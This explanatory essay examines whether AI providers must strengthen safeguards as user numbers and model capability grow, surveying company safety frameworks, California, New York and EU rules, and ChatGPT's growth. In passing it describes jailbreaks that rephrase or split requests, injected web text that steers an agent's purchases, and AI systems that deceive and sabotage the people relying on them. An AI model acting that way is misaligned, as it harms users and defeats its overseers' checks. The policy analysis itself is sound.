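# Duties of AI Providers to Strengthen Safeguards as Use and Capability Grow

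## What it means for safeguards to grow with an AI system

Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) services build in protections before release. For example, they train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and they close accounts that misuse it. After release, more people sign up and use the service for new kinds of problems, and the company connects it to other software and replaces its models with stronger ones. If the protections stay the same, they may no longer suit the service. The debate over scaling safeguards is about whether companies have a continuing duty to strengthen them as a service grows, which changes should trigger that duty, and who should enforce it.

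### Developers, deployers and safeguards

A developer is a company that trains an AI model, the large program that turns a request into an answer. A deployer is a company that offers a service running on a model, whether its own or someone else's. OpenAI is both, since it trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT on them. A bank that uses another company's model for its customer-service chat is only a deployer. A provider is either of these, so long as it runs the service and can change it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download is therefore not the provider of services that others run on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that nobody can recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

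The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines "provider" and "deployer" differently. Under its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is any person or body that uses the system for more than personal purposes, such as a hospital using a diagnostic tool it bought.

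A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Training changes the model itself, so that a chatbot declines when somebody asks how to make a bomb. A filter is a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. Monitoring detects patterns across many conversations, so a provider might close an account used to request four hundred versions of the same fake delivery notice. Access limits determine who may do what, for example by requiring proof of age. Security keeps outsiders away from the model and users' data, for example by requiring staff to enter a code from a phone when they log in.

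None of these safeguards is reliable alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps, and attackers keep finding new methods as developers train against the old ones. The usual remedy is "defence-in-depth", which uses several independent layers so that one may catch what another misses. Filters have to run on every request, and a human reviewer can read only so many conversations in a day, so both become more expensive as a service grows, while training costs about the same for a thousand users as for a billion.

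### The ways in which a service can grow

"Growth" covers at least five different things. Suppose a small company runs Spanner, a chat assistant for home repairs. It has 5,000 users, who each ask about two questions a week, and it can only write text. One answer in a million is dangerous, such as one that leads someone to work on a live wire. Two employees together check 1,000 answers a week.

Suppose the number of users rises to 5 million and nothing else changes. Spanner now answers 10 million questions a week instead of 10,000, so dangerous answers go from roughly one every two years to ten a week, even though the assistant is as good as it was.

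If the same 5,000 users each start asking forty questions a day, the weekly total rises to 1.4 million. The two employees, who used to check one answer in ten, now check fewer than one in a thousand.

The range of tasks can widen while both of those numbers stay the same. Users who came for help with dripping taps start to ask whether a tenant may withhold rent, or which painkiller to take for a sprained wrist. The company wrote its filter for gas and electricity, so it lets these questions through.

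Access to tools and data also creates new risks. If the company connects Spanner to users' e-mail and payment cards so that it can order parts, a wrong answer can lead to a wrong purchase, and a dishonest seller can plant text on a web page to try to steer what Spanner buys.

Finally, the company might replace the underlying model with a more capable one. The new model can explain how to disable a burglar alarm. The old one could not, so nobody had noticed that Spanner had no rule against doing so.

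These five kinds of growth differ in who starts them. A company decides when to add a tool or a new model, and it can test the result before switching it on. Users, the number of their questions and what they ask about can all change without anyone at the company touching the system, so the company has to monitor them. A deployer that rents its model may also have to monitor for changes in ability, if the developer upgrades the model. The first four kinds of growth mostly raise exposure, which is the number of people, systems or decisions that a failure could reach. Greater ability mostly changes how bad a failure can be.

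### How ChatGPT grew

ChatGPT has grown in all five ways at once. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced 100 million weekly users on November 6, 2023 (Brady, 2023, *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, reports almost 350 million a year later and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million at its developer conference that October, and CTV News reported 900 million in late February 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion on September 29, 2026, twelve times the number Altman had announced less than three years earlier.

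The figures are OpenAI's own, and they count accounts and browsers, so a person with two accounts appears twice. The company calls the 1.2 billion its "collective" total, which may include products other than ChatGPT. Rivals report monthly users instead. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, gives a billion for Google's Gemini app and more than a billion for Meta AI, and warns that neither number is directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly one. Anyone who wants to tie a duty to a user count therefore has to define what to count.

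Use per person rose as well. Chatterji and colleagues found that daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans grew nearly sixfold, from 451 million in June 2024 to 2,627 million a year later. Messages per weekly user grew among users from every sign-up period. The researchers attribute this partly to better models and partly to people slowly discovering new uses for abilities the models already had.

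Traffic to OpenAI's models from other companies' software has grown faster than the number of users. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records the figures Altman gave at the October 2025 conference. Between 2023 and 2025, weekly users grew eightfold, while text passing through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on its models, grew thirtyfold, from 200 million to 6 billion tokens a minute (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). A 2026 OpenAI post reports more than 15 billion tokens a minute, though weekly users had grown only from 800 to 900 million.

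What people ask for has also changed. Between July 2024 and July 2025, in Chatterji and colleagues' sample, writing fell from 36% to 24% of use and searching for information rose from 14% to 24%. Requests to make or analyze images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%, with a jump in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image tools. A 2026 paper with the same title as theirs, *How People Use ChatGPT*, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In each country, conversations in which users mainly express feelings or views had grown to roughly a fifth of the total. The paper concludes that safety testing will miss the typical conversation in these markets if it puts English first and treats emotional support and practical tasks as separate subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also records that some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in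 languages that are scarce in their training data. A service's safeguards can therefore become inadequate just because it gains users in new places.

ChatGPT has kept its name while the models behind it have changed from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5 to the GPT-6 series. The service has also gained web search and image generation, and in September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents, which are programs that can take on ongoing responsibilities and act for a user with little supervision.

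### Three kinds of duty, and four places they come from

If a duty applies only at release, the provider tests the system, adds suitable safeguards, and has no further obligation once the service goes on sale. Much product law starts from that moment, and the AI Act defines "placing on the market" as the first time a company makes a system available in the EU.

A duty to maintain safeguards continues afterward, but it only requires the provider to keep them working as well as they did on the first day, for instance by repairing a filter once users learn to get around it. The Act's "post-market monitoring" is largely a duty of this kind, since providers collect experience from the use of their systems to spot any need for correction.

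Under a scaling duty, the required standard rises when use or capability grows. The stronger requirement takes effect at a trigger, which is a measured change in something like user count or test results. If a service gives *N* answers a week and a fraction *p* of them do harm, it causes about *N* × *p* harms a week. Maintaining safeguards keeps *p* constant. When Spanner went from 5,000 users to 5 million, *N* rose a thousandfold, and so did the harm, even if the company maintained every safeguard perfectly. A scaling duty would have required the company to lower *p*.

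How far *p* must fall is a separate question. Holding the weekly total steady would mean cutting *p* by a factor of a thousand, which may be more than any safeguard can achieve. A milder duty would require only the extra measures whose benefits now outweigh their burdens because more is at stake. A provider could also comply by slowing growth, for example by capping sign-ups or holding back a new tool until the protections are ready.

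Some existing rules fall between maintenance and scaling. A "substantial modification" under the Act is a change to a system after release that either was not foreseen in the first assessment and affects the system's compliance, or alters its intended purpose. A new model or a link to users' bank accounts might well qualify. A thousandfold rise in users of an unchanged system does not seem to fit the wording. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of practices for leading developers, has a similar emphasis on changes to the system. It suggests a new risk assessment when a model gains access to tools or plugins, though it also recommends monitoring systems after release for unexpected developments.

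The source of such a duty affects its force. An ethical duty binds a provider regardless of the law, and the usual grounds are that the provider creates the risk, profits from the service and is best able to change it. The British document hints at such a duty in stating that leading AI companies have "a particular responsibility" to research safety, although the government stressed that it was mandating nothing.

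A company can also bind itself by a promise. The main examples are safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous abilities to stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, that four more joined later, and that twelve had published one by December 2025. All twelve policies provide for their own revision, so a company can tighten its promise as it learns more, but it can also loosen it.

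Liability law usually applies after harm has occurred. The person harmed can sue and may win compensation if the provider failed to take the care that the law expects. The provider gets no list of required precautions in advance, but the prospect of paying compensation gives it a reason to take them. Regulation sets requirements beforehand, and a public body oversees them. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as this kind of regulation, with obligations that scale with a system's capabilities and the setting in which it operates.

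The four sources can overlap. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. This gives a company's promise the force of law, though the company still drafts much of its content. One source can also apply without another. For example, someone can consistently believe that providers ought to strengthen their safeguards and that a statute would be a poor way to make them do so.

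### Five views and what divides them

Positions on scaling safeguards fall roughly into five camps. The first holds that safeguards should strengthen with a model's capability, however few people use it. The second would tie duties to the number of users, as EU law already does for the largest online platforms. The third would treat AI providers like the operators of pipelines, dams and roads, who must upgrade when more people come to live or travel within reach of a failure. The fourth, made up of some lawyers, holds that ordinary liability law already requires all this, because the care it demands rises with the harm a company can foresee. The fifth opposes a duty to keep strengthening safeguards, arguing that it would cost more than the harm it prevents or would fall on the wrong party.

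Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether risk grows with use and capability, and if so how fast, since a service with many users also has more people to report its faults and more money to fix them. Another is whether providers strengthen their safeguards voluntarily, out of conscience or concern for their reputation, in which case a legal duty would add little. A third is whether rules written for pipes and concrete, where an engineer can calculate the load and knows which repair will bear it, can work for a technology whose failures are much harder to predict.

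## The view that safeguards should follow capability

The capability view holds that safeguards should strengthen as a model gains dangerous abilities. Of the five views, it has had the most influence on what companies do. The leading developers organized their safety frameworks around it, and rules in California, New York and the European Union now build on those frameworks.

### Why ability might matter more than numbers

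The view is strongest for rare and enormous harms. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder if given the means. A service with 5,000 users then has about a 0.5% chance of serving such a person. If its model gives that person a 10% chance of killing 10,000 people, the expected toll is five deaths, which is very high for so small a service. If the model cannot help with weapons at all, the expected toll from this source is zero, even with a billion users.

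These invented figures probably understate the danger, because somebody who wants a weapon will look for the model that helps most and sign up for it. A thief who copies a model's weights needs no account, so the theft would not appear in a user count. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, therefore covers stolen weights as well as misuse of its products. It also covers some models that only Anthropic's own staff use.

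Another reason to tie safeguards to capability is that a provider can test a new model before release but cannot test a surge in users, which matters most when nobody can undo the harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, a danger qualifies for tracking only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A harm that builds up slowly and that the company could still correct falls outside the policy, however many people it reaches.

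Tying safeguards to capability also spares services that do not need them. For example, a spelling checker with a billion users has little need for a filter against questions about nerve agents.

Tying safeguards to capability does little to address ordinary harms. The number of dangerous answers from Spanner, the imaginary home-repair assistant, grew with its number of users, although its model had gained no new ability. Supporters can accept this limit because they usually offer the view as an account of catastrophic risk. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophes and handles other harms through its usage rules and separate research.

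### How an if-then commitment works

Developers usually put this view into practice through if-then commitments. A developer promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain safeguards will be in place before the company releases the model or, in some cases, develops it further. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, proposed such policies in 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, cites METR's proposal as one of its sources.

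1. The developer writes a threat model, which is an account of who could cause what harm, by what route, and what stops them today. For biological weapons, one answer is that plenty of people have a science degree and few have the practical knowledge to make and spread a pathogen. Without this step, testers may end up measuring the wrong thing. A model can do well in a virology exam without removing the obstacle that holds an attacker back.

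2. The developer sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the obstacle would fall. Anthropic places one where a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to produce and use such weapons. OpenAI's comparable tier also fixes a baseline, since it asks how much the model adds to the tools available in 2021. A baseline that moved forward each year would make every new model look harmless beside the last one.

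3. The developer tests the model. Nobody can run the real experiment, so testers use proxies such as written plans or laboratory puzzles. The proxies work better in one direction than the other. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability, while a model that passes may or may not have it. Testers can also fail to draw out everything a model can do, and OpenAI accordingly treats a single round of results as a lower bound.

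4. The developer matches the threshold with safeguards, either as a list of controls or as a result that the controls must achieve, such as stopping a small team from getting useful help.

5. Someone with authority compares the safeguards with the requirement and decides whether to release the model, hold it back or strengthen its protections first. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute on AI governance, Anthropic's first policy included a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready before the next level.

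A model's abilities can also jump between tests. Anthropic's first policy therefore required new tests whenever "effective compute", the computation used in training adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. It also aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that a model would need about six times more effective compute to get from there to the dangerous level. Because six times is more than the fourfold growth that triggered new tests, no model should have passed both levels between two tests. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that its methods could not confidently predict such a margin, and concedes that some of its early tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

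Providers make the promise early to settle the question before a finished product and a launch date make that harder. The promise also gives engineers a target. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the policy's successes.

### The first use of ASL-3

Anthropic's early policies sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Every Claude model ran under ASL-2 or lower until May 22, 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

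A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, a public account of the model's abilities and risks, describes one test in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%.

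Anthropic said it would apply the stronger ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution while it continued to study whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them. It could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under ASL-2. The two models went to many of the same customers, but Anthropic protected them differently because their capabilities differed, as the capability view recommends.

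The protections had two parts. The deployment part aimed at preventing misuse. The plan Anthropic had published in October 2024 had four layers:

- access controls, which let vetted users such as safety testers work with fewer restrictions;
- classifiers, a kind of filter that scans requests and answers while the model is still writing;
- slower monitoring that examines suspicious conversations in more depth;
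- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past a model's safeguards.

The security part was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, and Anthropic reported more than a hundred controls. Some required two people to approve access. Others limited how fast data could leave the company's most sensitive systems, which makes theft harder because the weights are a very large file.

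The episode is good evidence that a threshold can get work started early, since Anthropic published its plan seven months before it needed the protections, but weaker evidence that a threshold binds the company that sets it. On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exempt all sophisticated insiders, where it had previously exempted only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic's reason was that its weapons scenarios involve large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and a widely shared jailbreak is likelier than a theft to cause that. So even though capability set the threshold, the number of people who could reach the model helped determine which safeguards the company thought it needed.

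### Three current frameworks

The best-known frameworks share the if-then structure but differ in how much they fix in advance. Google DeepMind describes its framework in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post the company updated in April 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025, with a Frontier Governance Framework for legal duties, May 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 |
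| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement; for legal duties also nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
| Levels | Four thresholds | High and Critical; three tiers in the legal framework | Tracked levels for less extreme risks, critical levels for severe ones |
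| After a crossing | The company's planned protections for that threshold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Safety case review before release, and before large-scale internal use of models that greatly speed up AI research |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
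| Updating | Risk report every three to six months | Yearly review of the legal framework | Revision as research and experience accumulate |

OpenAI's approach stays closest to the original pattern of defined levels, each with a stated consequence. When it published its legal framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. But the legal framework counts a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, a much lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework.

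DeepMind relies on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its critical levels are capability levels at which a model without protections might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 it added tracked levels, which are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner and give some warning before a model reaches a critical level.

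Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed rules. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the lists of controls for future safety levels, which the company had come to consider too rigid. The policy now describes the arguments a developer should be able to make. At the lower weapons threshold, for example, a developer should be able to argue strongly that its products, or its weights if stolen, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy now uses the ASL label only for protections already in use.

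That change came with a weaker promise. Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own, because rivals might not follow them. For the first weapons threshold, it promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry standard as well. For automated research, it promises a set of projects but does not guarantee how safe the result will be. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky (2026) expected the loss of "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy, though readers could easily have thought otherwise.

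Version 3 replaces fixed levels with two recurring documents, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and risk reports. The roadmap sets public goals for better protections, and Anthropic reports whether it meets them. By April 2026 it had met two, one of them a study of how different data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. The risk reports describe the company's models, the protections in place and the remaining danger, and must explain any notable change in the protections since the previous report. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. For a comparable model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish after judging that the model is significantly more capable. The schedule does not depend on how many people use Claude.

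Yet Anthropic does not base safeguards on capability alone. The first column of its table of thresholds is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one row depends heavily on use. That row covers AI systems that could sabotage the work of the people who rely on them. A system needs only moderate ability to act on its own and to deceive, but people must rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore be below the threshold when it helps with homework and above it when it writes and checks the code for its successor. Anthropic expects the row to apply first inside AI companies and later, perhaps, in governments.

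The heading does not mention the number of users. A few hundred engineers who let a model run their training systems would matter more under this row than a million people asking for recipes. Under the same row, though, a model's capabilities are only part of what makes it dangerous, and a company may have to strengthen its safeguards because people have started trusting an unchanged model with more. DeepMind's extra review for large-scale internal use is based on a similar idea.

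### What the laws require companies to update

Lawmakers in three places have taken over the if-then structure, but they have mostly left the thresholds for companies to write.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and its heaviest duties fall on companies that develop the most computation-intensive models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, what protections it applies and what would lead it to update the document. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. By default, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.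 It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can break the law by ignoring its framework, but no official has to approve the thresholds, so having an undemanding framework is not in itself a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to the Californian law. Large developers must publish a framework similar to the one California requires, review it every year and publish material changes. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours. The main difference from the Californian law is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will assess the large developers and publish a report each year. The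 attorney general can also sue, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is the easiest way for a developer to show that it meets the AI Act's binding duties for the most powerful models. A signatory assesses its safety framework at least every 12 months and sends updates to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, within five business days of adopting them. It also files a report on each model, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, and generally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The signatory must update a report sooner if something seriously undermines that explanation. The Code's examples include new abilities, access to new tools, a serious incident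 and a material change in how people use the model or in the systems that contain it. Since August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to fine developers that breach the Act.

The Code comes closest to a duty to scale safeguards, because a change in use can reopen the question of whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It is less clear whether an increase in users counts as such a change if the new users do what earlier users did. OpenAI already records its reasons for accepting a model's risk and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might stop holding. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI must update the framework if a model's abilities change materially or if new integrations raise the risk.

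How much these documents constrain a company depends on whether it treats them as its real policy. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. In his commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took this as a sign that a company can prepare one submission for the law and another "for real". He doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that would be hard for a determined developer to game. The statute and the company define catastrophe differently, so a separate legal document is not in itself suspicious. But it means SB 53 does not necessarily bind Anthropic to the better-known promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

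### Proposals to block models that cross a threshold

On November 30, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for stricter arrangements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, offered five principles for legislation. He wants companies to assess risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. He also wants mandatory outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors.

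The remaining principle is that regulators should enforce a duty to strengthen safeguards as capability grows. As La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarizes it, regulators could block the training or release of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Amodei (2026) had given the reason in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that abilities were advancing so fast that companies had to slow them down to give risk prevention time to catch up.

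In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman offer a parallel proposal as a starting point for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before reaching each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the safeguard is monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why.

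Altman and Brockman also suggest perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a different way to mark the thresholds. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Anyone with access to the model can compute its perplexity on a fixed set of texts, with no need to agree first on what would count as a convincing bioweapons test. But perplexity tracks general ability and is a poor measure of particular dangers. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in what they can do once their developers have trained them further and given them tools. Regulators could use perplexity to decide when to look closely at a model, but they would still need other tests to decide what safeguards it requires.

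Some critics think both companies are asking for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who answered Amodei by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Other critics doubt that thresholds can do as much as Amodei wants them to.

### The difficulty of measuring thresholds

A threshold can trigger a duty only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it, and the companies that wrote the thresholds have found this hard. In the post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described its capability thresholds as far more ambiguous than it had expected.

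Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which triggers a stronger duty, "has proven difficult to operationalize", according to the company's changelog. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up enough to fit two years of normal progress into one, for reasons that probably include AI's own contribution. If a normal year multiplies both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms by three, effective compute grows ninefold, and a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall rate of progress, not the productivity of individual researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress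 slowed, leaving the total rate level. AI could therefore be doing a large share of the research without triggering the stronger duty.

OpenAI ran into a similar difficulty with cyberattacks. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. The Critical level calls for safeguards during development as well as before release, but the model already existed by the time OpenAI learned that this strictest duty might apply.

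When tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, developers usually treat it as crossed, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and as OpenAI says it has also done. This is a sensible precaution, and it places the burden of poor tests on the company that builds the model. But it becomes less useful once models score too high for any test to rule out a danger. Every new model is then treated as having crossed the threshold, so the threshold no longer separates models that need stronger safeguards from those that do not.

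In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects that auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to approve, and that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. He also thinks the check comes too late, and compares it to braking only when the car is near the cliff. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or bar them from using a new model for that research for six months.

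His colleague Eli Lifland also prefers limits on computing power, but in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) he still wants governments to be able to block models. He expects contested judgments under any such system, but considers them better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

Westover raises a serious objection to thresholds that work automatically, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that more dangerous models need stronger safeguards. His alternatives would slow the arrival of such models, which may well be worth doing, but they would not determine how good a provider's filters must be for the model it is already running.

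When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model had crossed the research threshold then in force without relying on judgments more subjective than it wanted. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold. This partly avoids the problem, because it is easier to show that a new model is more capable than the last one than to show that it can replace a laboratory's staff. A company can use this comparison to decide when to reassess its safeguards, though it would still have to work out how much stronger they need to be.

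## The view that duties should follow the number of users

One reason to tie a provider's duties to its number of users is that counting users is much easier than finding out what a model can do. Another is that a modest flaw becomes a public problem once a large part of the public relies on the service. The European Union tied duties to user numbers in its Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the law's strictest tier, making it the first AI chatbot there.

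### Why size might matter by itself

An assistant that gives one user in 10,000 the wrong date for an election will probably mislead nobody if it has 5,000 users. The same flaw in ChatGPT's search feature would mislead more than 18,000 people in the EU, where about 185.6 million people used the feature in an average month between April and September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. A few scattered mistakes are unlikely to affect an election's outcome, but thousands of identical ones could change a close result.

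A popular assistant also weakens the usual ways of catching an error. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform* that a search engine prompts people to scan several sources, while ChatGPT offers a single coherent answer. If half a town asks the same assistant the same question, neighbors who might have corrected one another may share the same mistake.

Growth also makes protection cheaper per person. A review team that costs €10 million a year would cost €2,000 per user with 5,000 users, which no small company could afford, but only about five cents per user with 185.6 million. A safeguard that would have been unreasonable to expect at release can therefore become reasonable even if the model does not change.

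The number of users is also hard to dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI have both finished rounds of testing without being able to say whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. A company's servers already record most of the data it needs to estimate its users, and outsiders can compare the estimate with app downloads and web traffic. User counts reflect growth in use even when the model hasn't changed, though they are much less useful for preventing rare catastrophes.

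### How the law counts users

The DSA's adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2022) sets the threshold at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The lawmakers reasoned that the risks of a service with such reach "may have a disproportionate impact in the Union", so its provider should meet the highest standard of care. If the population grows or shrinks by at least 5%, the Commission must adjust the threshold to keep it at a tenth.

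Online platforms and search engines have to publish their average number of users for the past six months at least twice a year. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains whom to count. An online platform, such as a social network or a marketplace, counts everyone who sees its content, including people who have no account and buy nothing. A search engine counts only people who enter a query and see results. In both cases, a person who uses the website and the app should count once where possible, but the law does not allow a company to track people to ensure this. A company that can recognize bots may leave them out. The guidance does not bind the courts, and it leaves companies a good deal of room to choose their methods.

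A service that reaches 45 million users takes on the extra duties only after the Commission designates it a "very large online platform" or "very large online search engine". The Commission normally relies on the company's own figure but may use any other information, in which case the company has ten working days to respond. The duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company. They end only if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

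### What a designated service has to do

The central duty is a yearly assessment of "systemic risks", which the Act sorts into four groups:

- illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and the rights of children;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence.

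A provider must also assess these risks before it adds a function likely to have a critical impact on them. The assessment must consider regional and linguistic differences, which matters for chatbots whose safeguards work less well in some languages.

The provider must then adopt measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective against the risks it has found. The Act lists many options, including redesigning the service, adding moderators, checking users' ages and testing algorithms, but it leaves the choice to the provider. Independent auditors check compliance at least once a year at the provider's expense. They may not work for a fee that depends on the result, and no firm may audit the same provider for more than ten years in a row. If the auditors are not fully satisfied, the provider has a month to adopt their recommendations or explain why it will not.

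Regulators can demand data, and researchers vetted by a national authority can request it to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers from news sites. But access has been slow in places. According to the advertising trade publication PPC Land (2026), applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests that Germany's regulator received by the end of 2025.

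The DSA therefore has a single user threshold for stricter duties, at 45 million, with no second one at 100 or 200 million. A provider's obligations above 45 million can still grow, because its measures must be proportionate to the risk, and under the Act's preamble it should consider whether a harm could affect a large number of people. A provider whose user numbers have quadrupled since its last assessment ought to reach a different conclusion about which measures are enough. Whether it does depends on its own judgment and on how hard the auditors and the Commission press it.

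### ChatGPT's twenty months

OpenAI's published user figures can be used to calculate how long the law took to catch up with ChatGPT. Search Engine Land (2025) reported the early figures, in which ChatGPT's search feature grew from an average of 11.2 million monthly users in the EU to 41.3 million in one reporting period. Each later report showed further growth.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the threshold |
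|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 30, 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 31, 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 30, 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

If the average grew at a steady rate between the first two of these reports, it passed 45 million around the middle of April 2025. The monthly number of users had probably passed 45 million about two months earlier, because a six-month average lags behind a rising count.

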